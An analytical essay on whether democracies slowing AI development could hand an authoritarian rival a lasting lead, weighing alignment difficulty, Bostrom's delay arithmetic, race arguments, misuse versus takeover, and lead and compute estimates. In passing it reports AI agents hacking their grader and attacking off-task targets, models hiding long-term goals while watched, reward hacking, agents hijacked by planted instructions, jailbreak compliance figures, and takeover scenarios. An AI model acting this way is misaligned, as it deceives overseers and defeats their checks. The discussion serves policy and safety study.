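# Democratic overcaution and authoritarian dominance of advanced AI

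## What are the two errors, and why was one thought worse?

Several AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds in every field. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of it, and some of them want democracies to slow its development until the danger is smaller. Others often reply that an authoritarian state would then build it first and use it to make its rule permanent. Both sides fear an irreversible mistake, but they disagree about whether that mistake is moving too fast or too slowly.

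### Alignment, takeover and lock-in

An AI system's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions its developers built it to follow, such as a user, a company or a government. The system is *aligned* to that principal if it reliably tries to do what the principal wants, and *misaligned* if it pursues aims that the principal did not intend. Whether a system is aligned does not depend on whether the aims are good. A surveillance system that faithfully helps a secret police force find dissidents is aligned to that force.

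Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a system's aims into its code. They train it, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and what the system picks up may differ from what they had in mind. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a recent case in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small. Checking also gets harder as systems improve. A chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses that comparison to explain why people may struggle to supervise an AI more competent than they are. (Anthropic is the AI company that Amodei runs.)

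Safety researchers worry most about *AI takeover*, the permanent loss of human control to misaligned AI, with or without human extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports that experts' scenarios range from a single system that cooperates until it can seize power to a slow handover in which AI replaces people in one economic and political role after another.

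*Value lock-in* is a broader idea. It means that one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. An AI takeover could lock in whatever goals the AI was pursuing, but a dictator with a perfectly aligned AI could also lock in their own values.

### How hard alignment might be

Nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence. In 2023 Anthropic divided the possibilities, which it said range "from very easy to impossible", into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

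Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, drew the spectrum as a chart. Its axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible", and each curve shows how likely one camp considers each point on the axis. The landmarks are easiest to read as amounts of effort. The steam engine took inventors decades of tinkering. Apollo succeeded through a huge, organised programme. P vs. NP is a question about the limits of computation that experts have been trying to answer for half a century.

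In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gives reasons for taking the Apollo region seriously. He considered the models of late 2025 "pretty well aligned", and researchers could check the failures they had found so far because the models often wrote out their bad reasoning in plain text. His main worry was a kind of training that had barely begun, in which a model learns to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a business. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence. If a system develops its own long-term goals this way, it has a reason to behave well while its developers are watching, so that they don't change those goals. Once it does so, further training on results no longer corrects it. At the start of 2024 Hubinger put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20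 to 25 per cent, and nearly two years later he still ranked it as the most concerning route. That estimate is one researcher's judgement, but his reasoning explains why good behaviour in present systems cannot settle where on the axis the problem lies.

The answer matters for policy because it determines how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years.

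### Overcaution, undercaution and the asymmetry

*Holding back* means slowing, limiting or pausing AI development for safety. *Pressing on* means continuing at the pace that competition sets. *Overcaution* is holding back more than the actual difficulty of alignment warranted, and *undercaution* is holding back less.

Suppose alignment turns out to be a steam-engine problem that developers would have solved in the ordinary course of their work. A ten-year pause was then overcaution. Suppose instead that it is an Apollo problem and the leading countries paused for six months. That was undercaution, even though they paused. The yardstick is the real difficulty, which nobody can read off in advance, so a government can act sensibly on its evidence and still commit either error. (At the far end of Olah's axis overcaution drops out altogether: if alignment is impossible, no pause is too long.)

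Waiting for clearer evidence before choosing may not help either. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A decision-maker who cannot tell which world this is can still ask which error would cost more, and *the asymmetry* is the claim that undercaution is much the worse of the two. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and it may well be hard.
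2. If it is hard and developers press on, AI takeover may follow, and takeover is permanent.
3. If it is easy and developers hold back, the benefits of advanced AI arrive later. The delay ends, and it costs nothing permanent.
4. A real chance of losing everything for good outweighs a temporary loss, even if the temporary loss is the likelier one.
5. So while the difficulty is unknown, governments and developers should err towards delay.

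Joe Carlsmith states the second step bluntly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Some opponents of restraint admit that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down a great deal. Carlsmith writes that their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants above all to give humanity the option of restraint in case stronger evidence of danger appears. But he also says that one of the main ways restraint could do net harm is by ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

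### Bostrom's ten million years

The fourth premise is supported by a well-known calculation that predates the present debate. In "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible human lives are lost by postponing the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars, each able to sustain some 10¹⁰ people. Every second of delay then forgoes more than 10¹³ lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the figure rises to about 10²⁹.

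Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. An *existential risk* is one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and such a risk threatens that whole span, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. In a simplified calculation, if a civilisation could flourish for T years, lowering existential risk by p gains p × T years in expectation, while a delay of d years loses about d years. The two balance when d = p × T. If T is one billion years and p is one percentage point, d is ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". The number of stars doesn't affect the result because it multiplies both sides equally.

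Bostrom derives this result for utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, but it also applies to any view on which a significant part of what matters adds up across people and does not fade too quickly with distance in time.

The calculation does need the third premise, that delay does no permanent harm. It subtracts d years from the front of a very long future and assumes that the rest is as good as it would have been without the delay. But a tyranny that could never end might well count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which includes drastically curtailed potential. The calculation therefore favours whichever policy leaves the *total* existential risk lowest, and that is not always delay. If a pause cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point but raised the risk of an equally bad lock-in by one point, total risk would be unchanged, and the ten-million-year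 figure would give no reason to pause.

One objection to the premise is that people die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this objection and counts only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching at once is then better than never launching as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. In Bostrom's models where safety work reduces the risk over time, it is often better to wait, usually for a few years at most.

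How much this argument matters depends on how much weight future generations get. Someone who gives them full weight can accept all its numbers and still favour a long delay. The authoritarian objection is that delay could itself cause a permanent loss, so it is harder to set aside, even for someone who thinks such losses matter most.

### The authoritarian objection

Its fullest early statement is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Superintelligent AI could compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a *lead* of one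 to three years (the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's) could open a gap just as wide. If AI speeds up its own development enough, Aschenbrenner thinks, a lead of only months might be enough. The leading country could even disable a rival's nuclear forces. Superiority great enough to dominate all rivals is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*.

The next step in the argument is that China could get there first. Aschenbrenner expected it to outbuild the United States in power supply and data centres and to steal the algorithms it lacked, or even a finished model. If China was also less willing to slow down for safety checks and regulation, it could then overtake the United States. Democratic restraint adds to this risk because each month the leader delays out of caution gives a less cautious rival more time to catch up.

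Control at home would make the result permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic forces that obey one person, and AI systems that use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for disloyalty. Together, these would remove almost every threat that has ended past dictatorships.

The Gulf War comparison supports only the first part of this, that one side could crush the other's army. Saddam Hussein lost that war decisively but ruled Iraq for another twelve years because the coalition chose to stop. Aschenbrenner has only a forecast to support the second part, that the winner could govern a country forever.

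He says that his fear of dictators with superintelligence rests on more than democracies having better values. He does not know what the right values are, but he trusts free societies because they can find and correct their mistakes, and lock-in would end that. He also thinks that a pause of perhaps six months might be necessary at a critical moment, and he wants democracies to have a lead of about two years so that they can pause and still be ahead. If their lead were two months, he expects they would race with no margin for safety. On this view, democracies should use their lead to be cautious, and the mistake is to slow down by more than the lead allows.

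By 2026 the objection was standard. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, notes that calls to slow AI frequently meet the reply that the race would be lost. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues mainly for a slower pace, but it rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland would pause as soon as possible to seek a deal with China, but would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing, if China proved determined to race regardless. Both treat the rivalry as real but differ over how much restraint it allows.

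China is the usual example because it has capable AI laboratories, its own chip industry and a fast-growing electricity supply. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, it added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Anthropic also sets the democracies against the Chinese Communist Party in two scenarios for 2028. But the same logic applies to other authoritarian regimes. A regime that could not train a leading model might steal one, and Aschenbrenner mentions North Korea and Iran as possible thieves. He also thinks anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it, which ought to worry citizens of the democracies too.

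"Authoritarian" may not be the right test. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy describes how a country governs itself, and that what matters to everyone else is whether the country is aggressive. That is a fair objection to anyone who infers from China's surveillance state alone that it would seek world conquest. But Aschenbrenner does not claim to know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He bases his case on its record and the size of the stakes.

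For the objection to work, four things have to be true together:

1. Restraint loses the lead. Holding back has to let the rival overtake, which it would not do if the democracies spent only part of a long lead.
2. The rival aligns its AI. If it fails, the result is AI takeover, the very disaster that the asymmetry warns against. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the point where forecasts of dominance and of extinction part ways, since the first assume that the builders keep control. The link is less of a stretch than it may seem, because democracies can only be overcautious if alignment was easier than they feared, and it would probably then be easier for their rival as well.
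3. The lead becomes lasting rule. An advantage of months or years has to grow into a decisive strategic advantage, and that in turn into a regime that nobody can remove, even after its founders are dead.
4. That rule is catastrophic. It has to be bad enough to belong in the same comparison as AI takeover. A permanent government that left most people safe, prosperous and fairly free would be a real loss, but a much smaller one.

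## Does this catastrophe reduce to someone else's careless AI?

Suppose the democracies hold back, China takes the lead, and the result is a permanent disaster. That could happen in two quite different ways.

In one scenario, Chinese laboratories hurry, build a superintelligence that pursues aims nobody gave it, and lose control of it. The party leadership loses everything along with everyone else. The cause is still too little caution, though in China rather than the United States, so a supporter of restraint can reply that the world needed more restraint.

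In the other case, the AI reliably does what the Chinese leadership wants, and the leadership wants to rule everyone permanently. No engineer made a mistake, and another year of safety testing would only have made the system more reliable at carrying out the leadership's wishes.

These can be called the *careless route* and the *obedient route*. Only the obedient route leads to a catastrophe specific to the authoritarian objection. If losing the lead always led to the careless route, the objection would amount only to a warning that restraint works badly when only one side practises it.

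Debates about China often skip this distinction. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that people go straight to whether Chinese or American leaders are more righteous. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people.) The commenter says one has to ask first whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and then what its leaders would do with it.

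### Three cases

The answer depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Olah's axis, which runs from trivial to impossible, can be cut into three stretches.

| If alignment is | Who gets obedient AI | If democracies hold back and an authoritarian rival leads | Was holding back a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Any competent builder | The AI obeys the rival's rulers, who can use it to dominate | Yes. It was overcaution, because ordinary training was enough |
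| Of middling difficulty | Only careful builders | A careless rival loses control, and a careful one gets obedient AI | It depends on how long they held back and how careful the rival was |
| Very hard | Nobody | The rival loses control | No. Pressing on would have ended in AI takeover too |

The very hard case does not support the objection. An American company at the frontier would also have lost control, and sooner, because it was ahead. One-sided restraint postponed the disaster without preventing it, and gave others more time to see the danger.

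In the middling case, suppose anyone who wants to keep control of a superintelligence must first do *d* months of extra safety work. The democracies start *L* months ahead and hold back for *h* months, while the rival spends *r* months on safety. The rival overtakes them only if *h* is greater than *r* + *L*, and it keeps control of its AI only if *r* is at least *d*. Both can be true only if *h* is greater than *d* + *L*, which means the democracies must have held back for longer than the safety work required, by more than their whole lead.

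Suppose making the AI controllable takes six months of work, and the democracies are four months ahead but hold back for 18 months. A rival that does all six months of work finishes eight months before them and can control its AI. A rival that does only two months of work finishes a year before them but cannot control its AI. If the democracies had held back for eight months, they would have been overcautious by two months but would still have finished two months before the careful rival.

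On these assumptions, the obedient route always results from overcaution, even when alignment is moderately hard. So the objection describes a real harm from overcaution, the error that the asymmetry treats as minor. But it is generous to the objection to assume that obedience is all or nothing and that each side does its own safety work.

### When better alignment raises the danger

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents the two routes as a dilemma for anyone who builds AGI. A misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If the AGI is aligned, whoever gives it orders could subjugate everyone else. Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment, since a ruler cannot carry out a long plan through a system that does not reliably follow instructions.

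They take seriously the possibility that misaligned AI would be less dangerous than this. A system might have a bundle of competing habits rather than a single goal to maximise. Or its goals might be limited, closer to "have fun tonight" than to "maximize pleasure", so that unlimited power would do little to help it achieve them. They answer that a system built of habits could still learn to plan, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth, whose arrival nobody could be comfortable about even if every theory about their motives were wrong. That seems reason enough to count careless AI development as a possible route to catastrophe, though it doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is.

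The claim that obedient AI leads to tyranny has gaps too. An AI aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally would have nobody left to oppress, so whether alignment leads to tyranny depends on whom the AI serves. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but still be a poor tool for a dictator. Or a half-aligned system might carry out one catastrophic order while remaining a takeover risk in every other respect.

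The paper's distinction between static and dynamic alignment also matters for a regime that hopes to last. Alignment is *static* if the system's goals match its principal's goals now, and *dynamic* if they keep matching when the principal's goals change. If a leadership trains an AI to defend its present borders and later wants to use it for conquest, a statically aligned AI may resist the new plan. Dynamic alignment makes long and changeable plans possible, and so allows more misuse. A ruler who achieved only static alignment could start with an obedient AI and end up with a misaligned one, as a careless developer might.

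Existing techniques for shaping AI behaviour can serve authoritarian values as well as liberal ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, has another AI do the comparing, guided by written principles. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that go with, say, honesty, and alters them directly. A ministry can supply its own raters and principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Many safety researchers want AI to have *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction from outside, because it lets people fix a system that has gone wrong. It also lets whoever takes charge of the system redirect it to other ends.

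Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though how much depends on the technique and on who has access to the model. They do not think this justifies abandoning alignment, which may still reduce the total risk.

*Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (Friederich, 2023) makes a more pessimistic argument. It uses Bostrom's distinction between a transition risk, which arises while passing from one state of affairs to another, and a state risk, which lasts as long as a state of affairs does. Misaligned AGI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger falls close to zero once developers know how to align their systems and do so. Aligned AGI creates a state risk, because somebody could abuse it at any time. Benevolent operators may become corrupt or give way to worse ones. If the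 chance of catastrophic abuse were a steady 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 63 per cent over a century.

That steady rate is only an illustration, and the argument is weak here because institutions might lower the yearly risk over time, so the total need not approach certainty. Friederich doubts that they could, since laws about who may use an obedient AGI give the AGI no reason to resist a leader who breaks them. He proposes instead AGI that takes orders from no particular person, and compares it to universities and constitutional courts, which are useful partly because powerful people can't just direct them.

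This arrangement would protect better against domestic tyrants than foreign ones. Friederich concedes that states outside it would go on building AGI, and that the result would probably be either catastrophically misaligned or aligned with undemocratic operators. The democracies might then be highly vulnerable to attack. He also recognizes that the two dangers call for opposite policies. Building AGI before undemocratic states do is attractive if concentrated power is the greater danger, but very dangerous if misalignment is.

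### Is domination just another failure of caution?

A defender of the asymmetry could argue that the obedient route is also a case of undercaution. If caution means care about everything AI might do to humanity, and not only about losing control, then a government that builds a machine capable of ruling the world and hands it to one party has not been cautious enough.

That is a reasonable use of the word, but it breaks the link between the diagnosis and the advice. The asymmetry favours delay because researchers can use the time to make AI safer, but that research does nothing about a ruler who wants to dominate. The ruler who lacks caution in this wider sense is also not the one taking the advice, and a pause in California would not make the Politburo more scrupulous.

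The reply does hold for restraint that binds both sides, because nobody can lose control of a system, or rule through it, if nobody builds it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that slowing a race between firms or states should reduce both takeover and misuse, unlike many technical fixes. Both risks can therefore count as evidence that the *world* is too incautious, but they can't both count as evidence that a *democracy* should slow down alone.

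The obedient route can also end in carelessness. Friederich describes a dictator who uses aligned AGI to secure power and then lets it handle threats on its own, because it does so more efficiently. Over time the dictator hands over most of that power, by choice or otherwise, and can't get it back. This is loss of control in the ordinary sense, except that it happens later and through tyranny. It is hard to say how common this would be, because dictators tend to watch powerful deputies closely but also delegate a great deal to the ones they trust.

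### Safety research that both sides can use

Another reply is that democratic caution also benefits other countries. If a pause produces better alignment methods and researchers publish them, Chinese laboratories can use them too. Even one-sided restraint could then make a takeover by carelessly built AI less likely everywhere.

This is probably the best argument that holding back unilaterally does some good. But it also strengthens the authoritarian objection, because the rival gains the ability to make its AI obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention in a footnote that even if one AGI stays safely aligned, somebody could use the same techniques to align a different one with malicious goals. Alignment research would then have helped cause the catastrophe.

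It also undoes the result from the arithmetic. If the democracies have the same four-month lead and hold back for exactly the six months the alignment problem requires, they are not being overcautious. The rival skips the safety work, spends those six months making its models more capable, and ends up two months ahead. If it then copies the published method, it has both the lead and an obedient AI. The obedient route can therefore follow even from restraint that the difficulty of alignment fully justified.

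For that to happen, the rival has to keep control of its AI until the method appears, and the method has to work on systems more capable than those its inventors tested. The rival's laboratories also have to choose to use it, though they have every reason to want products that follow instructions. Theft would make this easier still because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) is effectively in the position of its designer. A small amount of further training can override much of what the original developer trained into it.

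Some safety research gives its user less fine control. The paper favours work on *robustness*, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and on *AI control*, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to misbehave. Both seem less useful to someone who wants to give an AI new and worse goals. But an authoritarian government could use control methods to stop its own AI from misbehaving, so the difference is one of degree.

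The reply shows that sharing safety research makes a catastrophe from careless AI somewhat less likely, and one from AI that obeys an authoritarian state somewhat more likely. Whether sharing is a good idea depends on which catastrophe is worse.

### Which route would a Chinese lead take?

If alignment is moderately difficult, the answer depends on how careful China's laboratories are. Judging by what they publish, they are not very careful. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls against China, so it has an interest in this finding.

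Chinese models may also undergo more testing than published results show. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests Chinese models and has found high risks in them. But *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the newsletter ChinAI, notes that most of the reported results are anonymised. Chinese officials may know much more about these models than foreigners do.

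The best-known figures come from American tests. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sent models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

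Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that had it develop working attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a similar result for Moonshot's next big model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, was reporting that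 Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

All of this bears only partly on the question, because refusing misuse and being aligned to a principal are different properties. A model that helps a stranger write malware is misaligned to its developer only if the developer wanted it to refuse, and a security service might well prefer a model that never refuses. Even a model that refused every dangerous request from the public could still be plotting against its developer.

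DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave way to nearly every jailbroken request, yet it was unusually compliant with the state's rules on speech. When CAISI later tested another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese, at rates close to those of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek had apparently put effort into what the government checks. This is some evidence that Chinese laboratories can get obedience where they want it, although teaching a chatbot to avoid certain topics is far easier than keeping a superintelligence loyal.

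Tests of hijacking are more relevant, because a hijacked AI agent is failing its principal. An agent is hijacked when instructions planted in, say, an email divert it from its user's task. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In 2026 none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models, but not as long as the American closed ones. On this measure at least, the best Chinese models had improved a lot in under a year.

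None of these tests covers Hubinger's main worry, a system that develops long-term goals and hides them. That risk depends more on whether laboratories look for loss of control at all. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, says that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. The authorities concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. If that is right, the laboratories are careful about what would get them into trouble with Beijing, and escape from human control has not ranked high among those concerns.

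AI safety may be becoming a higher priority in China. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), closely resembled international ones. Signing required little of them, but more substantial work has followed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests models for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. In October, it reported on ByteDance's new safety department and on DeepSeek's methods for countering reward hacking, in which a model games its score without doing the task. The LessWrong commenter's 2025 impression that China often seemed "to not even be thinking about the problem" is out of date.

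Western developers also fall short on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". It gave failing grades to three companies, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) identifies as xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). The index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The top American companies still scored best, but a careless takeover could start in either the United States or China.

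The evidence on China is thin as well as mixed. A former American diplomat writing in Just Security calls the US government's testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic", and says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the results went unpublished for months. The available evidence suggests that a Chinese laboratory racing today would probably be too careless to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. If the problem is easy, the AI would obey despite these shortcomings.

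But China might behave differently once it had taken the lead. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes laboratories on both sides to release models before testing them properly. By the same reasoning, a comfortable lead would give Chinese developers time to take more care, and a ruling party that prizes control would have a strong motive to make them do so. Long restraint by the democracies could therefore give China both the lead and the time it needed to make its AI obey.

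Some of the people Asia Society spoke to argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety in China, because laboratories have less left over for testing and evaluation. This argument suits Chinese companies, which want the limits lifted, but it is still plausible that a laboratory short of chips would cut its safety tests before it cut its next model. Such a laboratory would be less likely to take the lead, but more likely to lose control of its AI if it did.

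## Would holding back hand an authoritarian state the lead?

Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and Leavy (2026) responded within days with *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had already set much the same limit on slowing down as Aschenbrenner. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects.

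On that view, restraint loses the lead if it delays the leading state by more months than that state is ahead. Both numbers are uncertain, and the rival's speed may depend on what the leader does.

### How long is the lead?

The shortest recent estimate of the gap is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a closed model available to the public first matched the score of an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

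The same method gave 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The increase since then comes from the 29 days that passed, not from any decline in Kimi. The gap grows between the follower's releases and shrinks with each new one, so the follower looks closest on release day. On launch day, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three launches are weak evidence for a trend, but they give no sign that the lead is growing.

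Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In that time, closed models progress to tasks about 1.7 times as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, covers only cybersecurity and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, though he can see his own company's unreleased work.

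These figures differ partly because they measure different skills. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests to judge models from every period, since each test belongs to a particular era. An old test that every good model now passes won't show a real gap between them.

They also compare different groups of models, and the open-weight and Chinese groups only partly overlap. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves rather than release their weights. American laboratories also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best system on each side could be shorter or longer than any public comparison suggests.

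Bauschard raises the more basic question of what a country would be leading in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI at work in its factories. For the authoritarian objection, AI research is probably the skill that matters most, since whoever automates it first may improve fastest. General scores are only a rough guide to ability in AI research. A lead of three to twelve months seems a fair estimate, and six is a reasonable working figure.

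### The larger lead in chips

The gap in *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI, is much wider. Anthropic's paper on 2028 cites an analysis of production plans, according to which the chips made by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will have 4 per cent of the total processing power of those made by its American counterpart Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

Those percentages cover only what Huawei makes, and Chinese laboratories have more compute than that because they also use American chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Other estimates range from nine to one to eleven to one, and the highest is for a future in which the United States tightens its controls.

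This large advantage in chips gives a lead of only months, although the blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times the compute should be worth one to two years. One reason for the shortfall is that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out. They use much of the rest to serve customers. A country with far fewer chips can stay close by concentrating them on training.

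CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* goes further, arguing that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory, not how many chips each country has in total. China had enough to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. That may not last, because a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

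Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that Chinese laboratories stay close by relying on American technology. They smuggle in restricted chips or rent them in other countries. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. The laboratories also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

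The company bases two scenarios for 2028 on this. In one, the United States has closed both channels, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead keeps growing because more compute lets laboratories run more experiments and find better methods. In the other, the channels stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Neither outcome depends on whether American companies slowed down for safety.

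Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He first objects to the timetable. In January 2025, Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but the predicted decisive year is now 2028, and Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

Ding's second objection is to Anthropic's claim that a regime could field a new military capability within weeks. He has studied more than ten technologies with uses as broad as AI's, and they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

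The first objection has become less convincing. Ding allowed that AI might speed up its own development but gave the possibility little weight, and by September Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second objection, that a laboratory can train a model much faster than an army can reorganise around it, has held up better. If Ding is right about that, a lead of a few months is worth less than Anthropic thinks, and losing one matters less too.

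### What restraint costs

Some restraint would cost AI companies almost nothing. The main American safety bills of 2025 would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Alexander estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, compared with tens of billions to train a leading model. People at AI laboratories told him that the total cost, including staff time and delay, might be 1 per cent of training costs. He allows another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to 9.8-fold.

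If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and equal ratios of compute are worth equal amounts of time, a 2 per cent loss means a delay of three to six days. Even if Alexander's estimate is too low by a factor of five, and the rules cause a 10 per cent loss, the delay is two to five weeks.

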